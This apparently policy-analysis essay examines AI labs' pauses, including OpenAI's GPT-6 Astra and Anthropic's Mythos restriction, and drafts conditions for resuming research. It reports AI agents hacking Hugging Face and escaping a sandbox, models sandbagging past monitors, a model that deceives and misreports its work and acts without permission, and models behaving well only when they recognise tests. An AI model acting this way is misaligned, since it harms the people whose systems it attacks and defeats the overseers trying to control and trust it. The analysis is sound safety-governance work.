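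Outside testing was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI gave more weight to what Astra had done in the expert tests than to these results, which it could have used to argue that the model was still below Critical. That is sensible when the question is whether a model has an ability at all, since one clear success is better evidence than several failures.

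OpenAI paused after finding that it couldn't rule out Critical. When it made the Critical ruling 25 days later, it had already restarted the largest run, and it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The ruling therefore did not start another halt in development, although OpenAI's framework links a Critical ruling to one.

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on tests of behaviour. With the July incident in mind, it had designed a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this evaluation related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

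The pause had ended partly because of better monitoring, but there was also evidence against relying on the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told both models to underperform secretly on questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. There was no sign that Astra would underperform deliberately without being told to.

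The UK's AI Security Institute examined the same problem but could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and these were the tests most relevant to what had gone wrong in July. The institute noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A few more weeks might have let it finish, but OpenAI's framework did not require the company to wait.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first ruling. Those 27 days do not measure the delay, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

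Part of the restriction on hacking remains. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build an attack that proves a flaw is real. The less restricted version for approved defenders completed 92 percent. OpenAI could end the pause by releasing a useful model while withholding most of the ability that had caused concern. This would be much harder after a pause over AI research, because many customers pay for the same programming skills that speed up research.

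### Had OpenAI already passed its limit in July?

On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety advocates thought OpenAI should have declared the Critical level reached as soon as it understood the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the criteria, but pointed out that the framework requires attacks "of all severity levels" and that those in July might not have been serious enough.

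OpenAI did not directly answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was conducting a thorough review, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would take the completed review to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group under its framework. In September, it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given the July prototype that rating.

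The charge is strong under the framework's other condition, which a model meets if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or how to do it.

OpenAI could argue in its defence that the July agents relied partly on passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet. Finding exposed credentials is easier than breaking through security, although the agents did some of both. OpenAI could also argue that no single agent carried out the attack, because many agents pooled their work over several days. That defence is weaker, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents in the expert tests that helped establish its Critical rating.

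A Critical ruling in July might have changed little for the prototype, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July anyway. It could have mattered more for Astra. OpenAI said repeatedly that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but its technical report disclosed that on 19 July, agents running on another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. That model's later training differed from Astra's, but the incident was still a reason to suspect that Astra might be just as capable. OpenAI did not announce that suspicion for another 19 days.

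Johnson also revived a complaint from February, when critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its High rating for cybersecurity required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The agents in July worked for days, so that reply would be much weaker for the models behind them.

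### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was over a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

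Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Journal on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misstated what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky.

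These faults matter for AI research because a model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work would be a poor choice to write a successor's training code, even if it were well below every capability threshold. Cancelling the release, the announced remedy, does not by itself restrict the model's use inside OpenAI.

This pause never ended in the usual sense, because OpenAI moved on to another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It released that model on 17 November, 50 days after Jain's interview, and rated it High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a weakness related to GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonest reporting. The two faults may differ greatly in degree, and omission is usually less serious than lying. But without a published limit for dishonest reporting, outsiders can't tell how GPT-6.2 Astra passed when GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

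OpenAI normally publishes a model's capability ratings at launch, so cancelling a release can also leave a gap in the record. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come between a model rated below High for self-improvement and one rated High, so its rating would have helped show when OpenAI's models crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back a model several months before OpenAI did. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Anthropic said the reason was a leap in the model's hacking ability. It paused only the general release, and its own staff used the model and reported large productivity gains.

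Epoch AI later concluded, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (published in June), that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction was reasonable on that evidence, because exploiting a flaw is what does the damage, and seven months is a useful head start for defenders if they can keep it.

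The restriction on this class of model ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. As with Astra, the company had worked out how to sell the model while limiting access to the ability, which it had not found to be harmless. This took about two months.

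In the same month, Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI models and called for a global pause in AI development, but did not pause its own. After OpenAI announced its two-week halt in August, Anthropic said its safety guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The claim was bold because Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed in the preceding weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Just over three months later, Anthropic announced a pause of its own.

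## Writing conditions for resuming

A developer can't end a pause under an ML R&D threshold by removing the ability that triggered it, because it wants the model to stay just as good at AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic ended their pauses over hacking by withholding most of the models' hacking ability from ordinary customers, but withholding research ability from a company's own researchers would make the model useless for the work they want it to do.

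A resume condition therefore has to concern the safeguards around the model, the evidence about its behaviour, or the world outside the company. Which of these matters most depends on the reason for the pause. Better security reduces the risk of theft, and evidence of alignment reduces the worry that the model will sabotage its successor, but neither slows the company's research. An obedient, well-guarded model that doubles the pace of AI progress still halves the time everyone else has to prepare. If a developer paused because of acceleration, its resume condition needs to require either a limit on how much research the model does or a change outside the company.

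### Security for the weights

A security condition is clearest when it names the kind of attacker that must be kept from stealing the model's weights. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy required protection against non-state attackers for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. For a model that dramatically accelerated progress, it also required protection against states, and perhaps stronger security than that. A developer could satisfy such a condition by hiring a team to imitate the named attacker, giving it a stated budget and several months, and showing that the team failed to steal the weights.

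A developer can also satisfy the wording of a security condition without being as secure as intended. Google says its security levels follow the goals and principles of RAND's scale, not the specific measures RAND lists. This is a fair reading, since RAND itself warned against treating the lists as a compliance regime, but it means a company could announce level 3 without having any particular one of those measures in place. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a different gap. If the company couldn't put the higher safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means until it could. Such interim measures need an expiry date, or they may become permanent.

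The ability to stop a model quickly is easier to test. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which relies on isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

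Thirty-five seconds is a good condition because an outsider can time it in an unannounced drill. The drill wouldn't show whether anyone would give the order in a real emergency. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the chance to stop the run that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised against stopping it.

### A safety case for a model that does research

A safety case for this kind of model starts with a specific claim. A developer might claim, for example, that its agents can write training code for six months, under stated controls, without sabotaging a successor. It could argue that the model cannot sabotage a successor, that it is not inclined to, or that the developer would catch it in time. The first argument is weak for a model that has just passed a threshold for research ability, so the case depends mostly on alignment and monitoring.

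Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required something close to this, called an "affirmative case". The company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would describe evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, the monitoring and other safeguards, and the company's overall reasoning. The requirement suited the risk of sabotage but did not cover acceleration, because a model can speed up research dangerously without having any goals of its own.

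Google's review of residual risk is more thorough. Reviewers may consider how likely the safeguards are to be circumvented, deactivated or subverted, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and the model's record of incidents. If an incident later changes the safety case materially, the case goes back to them. But the standard is weak, because Google requires only that the increase in the likelihood of harm be "acceptable", gives no number, and says that safeguards should balance safety with innovation.

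In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation on training runs and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that these can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each new level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

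Such an argument can go wrong if it assumes that the model is no more likely to misbehave when the monitors are weak. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million research tasks a year and attempt something seriously harmful in 1 of every 100,000. That makes 100 attempts a year, and if monitors miss 1 percent of them, one succeeds. But if the model misbehaves mainly where it expects nobody to notice, the monitors might miss half of the attempts, and 50 would succeed.

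A company could most easily satisfy this condition only on paper by letting the people who want to restart both write and judge the safety case. To guard against this, a second team could write the best case against restarting, and the company could publish both. The safety case should also state in advance which results would refute it, such as monitors missing more than 1 in 100 planted attacks.

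### How many clean tests are enough

GPT-6 Astra drew 34 higher-severity flags in about 54,000 simulated tasks, or about 1 in 1,600 (0.063 percent). Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,100. At 0.063 percent, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would get 630 such flags a day.

Suppose a resume condition requires a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is:

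(1 − p)^n

When this chance is 5 percent, p is approximately 3 ÷ n. A developer that sees no failures in n tasks can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n, and needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. A perfect result on 54,000 tasks would have shown only that Astra's rate was below 1 in 18,000. At the rate OpenAI measured, Astra would be flagged about 190 times in 300,000 tasks.

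Each failure increases the number of tasks a developer needs:

| Failures seen | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |
| 5 | About 1,050,000 |

A large developer has enough compute to run this test on short tasks. Running at once, 1,250 copies of the model can finish 300,000 tasks in ten days if each task takes an hour. If each takes three days, the test needs 90,000 copies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went wrong on long tasks, so the behaviour that matters most also takes the most compute to test.

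The tasks must also differ from one another. A developer might produce 300,000 tasks by writing 3,000 scenarios and making 100 small variations of each. If the model behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the developer effectively has 3,000 tests, which can show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model passes by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a failure. If the company makes five rounds of ineffective fixes and retests after each, the model has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^5). A report that mentions only the successful round would look like good evidence.

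### When the model recognises the test

The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the 300,000 tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results is enough to limit the failure rate in deployment. The developer usually doesn't know what share the model recognises, so it can't simply correct for this.

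This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. It may have learned in training that caution is rewarded in certain situations, and tests often resemble training more than real work does.

If a model may be behaving well because it suspects a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't help. A developer can instead replay real tasks from its own records, or add opportunities to misbehave to otherwise genuine work. It can also compare how the model behaves when its written reasoning mentions a possible test and when it doesn't, but this works only if the reasoning reliably shows what the model suspects.

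In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist warns that such reasoning is becoming less reliable because it increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing any down (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's alignment results may therefore improve while it loses the means to check them.

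Good behaviour in one area may not carry over to another. The agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a boundary against manipulating people, as Pachocki notes, but they broke into computers in ways that went against the spirit of their training. A test that covered only manipulation might have found nothing wrong.

A developer can make an alignment condition easy to pass by training on the test, choosing scenarios that give the model little incentive to misbehave, or deciding after seeing the results which failures count as serious. To prevent this, the condition should define a serious failure with examples, and someone outside the training team should keep the tests secret until the model is finished.

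### Outside sign-off

An outside assessor needs access to the company's systems and staff to judge a restart properly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The assessments would run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. GovAI also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

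A resume condition must also give the assessor the power to refuse a restart, and require a ruling on that particular restart, since a quarterly report could arrive long after a two-week pause has ended. If the assessor cannot refuse, a company can call a visit "independent review" and restart whatever the assessor thinks. It can also ask the assessor a narrow question, such as whether a safety case exists, without asking whether it is convincing.

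Qualified assessors are scarce, and AI companies often choose their own. In September 2026, OpenAI supported two California bills aimed at this problem. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that one would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations, and the other would set rules for the independence and accountability of AI auditors. Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, would prefer the federal government to set the standards.

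### A minimum waiting period

A fixed wait requires no judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that for a set number of days, people inside a company may use a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model) only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. It would begin when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so that the company could not later substitute a different version.

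Training could continue during the wait. annawang decided against blocking it because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because research ideas would pile up and might produce a sudden jump when training restarted. The proposal therefore controls who uses a model but does not stop the company from making a stronger one. Lotz reported a similar trial at Anthropic of a 14-day wait, but it covers only research on the capabilities of later models.

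A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a developer produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to the time between generations. If it produces one every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's Critical level, the same wait adds 50 percent. The developer would then be under much more pressure to shorten the wait, just when longer tests might be most useful. annawang expects some problems, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, to take longer to appear in more capable models.

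A waiting period is the easiest condition to meet without making anything safer, because it ends whether or not anyone runs a test. If it is the only condition, managers can schedule the launch for the day it ends, so it works best as a minimum alongside other conditions.

### Rivals and governments

For acceleration, the most relevant condition may be that other companies accept the same limit. A developer could promise to restart capability research only when named competitors have comparable safeguards, or at least promise to share a slower schedule with them. Google accepts part of this reasoning when it says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

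If a developer makes resuming conditional on what its rivals do, it would need evidence of their internal practices, because matching wording in two published frameworks proves very little about them. It would also have to decide what happens if a rival refuses to meet the condition. If the pause then continues indefinitely, the developer will probably abandon the condition. If a refusal ends the pause, any one rival can end it for everyone.

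Government consent has a partial precedent. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that security concerns had led the Trump administration to ask OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Such approval would do little to address an ML R&D threshold, since a list of approved customers doesn't restrict the developer's own researchers. A useful consent condition would name an agency and require that it receive the evidence and give a written decision about internal use.

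Few agencies are ready for that role. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The institute hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. A company could also turn government consent into a formality by notifying an agency and treating silence as approval.

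### A model clause

The clause below combines several of these conditions because each has gaps that another can partly fill. A drafter should replace the numbers with ones that fit the company's models and workload.

1. Scope. This clause applies from the day the company rules that a model has reached the ML R&D threshold, or that it cannot rule this out. From that day, nobody may use the model, or any model derived from it, to develop a more capable successor. The company also halts any training run that the model helped to design. The framework in force on that day governs the pause until it ends. The company may add conditions, but may replace one only if the outside assessor confirms that the new condition is at least as demanding.
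2. Evidence. Before a restart, the company must show all of the following:
   - An outside team imitating a named class of attacker spent at least 60 days trying to steal the weights and failed.
   - With 95 percent confidence, the model takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks typical of the planned work. None of these tasks appeared in its training.
   - The monitors caught all of 300 acts of sabotage that an outside team planted in real work.
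   - A safety case covers the planned use and names the results that would refute it.

The paused model may search for flaws in the safeguards, but it may not write or grade the tests or draft the safety case. The company reports every attempt at every test.
3. Decider. The outside assessor and the board's safety committee receive the same evidence, and each rules before learning the other's decision. Work restarts only if both approve. The company may not replace the assessor during a pause.
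4. Staged restart. For the first 30 days, the model works only on security and alignment, with at most 5 percent of research computing power. For the next 60 days, it may also work on successor models, with at most 25 percent, and a person reviews every change it makes to training code or data. Each further increase needs a new decision under item 3.
5. New pause. The company returns to the previous stage, or from the first stage to a full pause, within 24 hours if the model escapes its permitted environment, monitors miss a planted attack, or someone gains unauthorised access to the weights. Permission to use the model ends when a new version has four times the effective compute or has had six months of further fine-tuning.
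6. Publication. Within seven days of pausing, the company publishes what it has stopped and what it hasn't. Within seven days of a restart, it publishes the evidence, both rulings and any dissent. The assessor decides which details to withhold for security.

The number of planted attacks, 300, comes from the same formula as the number of clean tasks. If the monitors catch all 300, the company can be 95 percent confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of similar attacks. That confidence does not extend to different kinds of attacks, and a highly capable model might think of some that the outside team did not.

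The caps on computing power limit how much the model can accelerate research. If the model doubles the progress that researchers get from the computing power it uses, a 25 percent cap limits the company to 0.75 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.25, times its former rate of progress. A company that objects to the cap can argue that faster progress is safe, but it must do so in the safety case.

The limits on new versions come from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which used them to decide when a model needed a full assessment. Six months may be too long if AI has already sped up a company's research.

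### Three ways around the clause

A company can rewrite its threshold during a pause so that the paused model no longer reaches it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was revising its Preparedness Framework while its largest training run was on hold. In July it had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, as Constantin reported, and had described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The framework was written mostly in 2023, so there was good reason to revise it, and OpenAI restarted the run ten days after the announcement without having replaced it. But nothing in the framework would have stopped the company from changing the rules before restarting.

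Item 1 of the model clause prevents this by keeping the old text in force. It allows a replacement because a frozen condition may turn out to be pointless, for example if its test contains impossible questions. A voluntary clause can't stop the company from withdrawing its whole framework, so a developer that wants others to rely on its promise would have to put it in a contract or in the document that a law obliges it to follow.

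A developer could also get around the clause by letting the paused model build the safeguards needed to end the pause. In August, OpenAI said it expected models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. Banning the paused model from this work would have a serious drawback. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how training generalises soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, developers might never get the evidence needed to end a pause that excluded all such help.

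The model clause distinguishes between work that people can check easily and work that they can't. If the model reports a hole in a sandbox, an engineer can test it. If it writes a monitor with a deliberate blind spot, the monitor may pass every test that people think of. Older models could write the monitors instead, but they might be too weak to understand what the new model is doing. The company may then have to accept a longer pause, or restart with tighter limits on what the new model can access.

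A company may also set the restart date to suit its sales plan. If it is preparing to sell shares, it has investors to satisfy, and each week of delay has a visible cost, while nobody can point to the accident that a longer pause prevented. It helps to require two separate rulings and to continue the pause when there is no decision. But a company that hires and pays its assessor can pick a lenient one before any pause begins. A public body or a fund shared by several developers could appoint the assessor instead.

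Commercial pressure doesn't always favour an early restart. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because of the demand Astra placed on its computers. A company short of chips can sell some of the computing power a research pause frees. The pressure to restart would be much stronger if the pause also covered release.

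### Proposals for shared limits

A clause in one company's framework doesn't bind its competitors, and by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were arguing for limits that would apply to all developers. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki argued that policies such as the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy should develop into widely mandated safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

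Lehane repeated the call three days later and asked governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop. He said companies should meet a safety bar even if doing so slowed capability growth. Around the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult.

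On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, which would be a condition for resuming across the whole industry.

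The post suggests perplexity as a shared measure, although perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

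Downes's criticism of movable limits is too harsh. A fixed limit might be unnecessarily strict once safety methods improve, and a limit that rises only after proof of better safeguards would still restrain companies. But OpenAI hasn't said who would judge that proof. If each company judged its own, Downes would be right.

The proposal could be more demanding than it seems. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI says its ability to rely on models' written reasoning is already declining. Depending on the number chosen for the threshold, the strongest current models might be close to it or past it. Companies would therefore have a direct interest in choosing a lenient number, so governments or independent researchers should propose one first.

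In September, according to Constantin, OpenAI halted training and tests of its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a sandbox. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost", which supports its argument that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. It had restarted its largest run only on 28 August, which shows why permission to resume should include conditions for stopping again.

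Critics have questioned whether the people making these proposals should set the pace. Responding to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A shared slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* similarly finds the warning odd coming from the person who runs research at "the company shipping fastest".

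The objections are a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the thresholds or decide who has met them, but neither shows that the proposed limits are wrong. Pachocki, Lehane and Amodei have all called for government rules as well as voluntary action. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a role to both collective action among developers and government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

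Defence is the hardest case for a shared limit. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for protection against other AI systems. If a limit exempted defensive work in general, almost any project could qualify, because a model that can secure a network can usually attack one. annawang proposes a narrower exception. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for one specific incident, and a standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed number of days.
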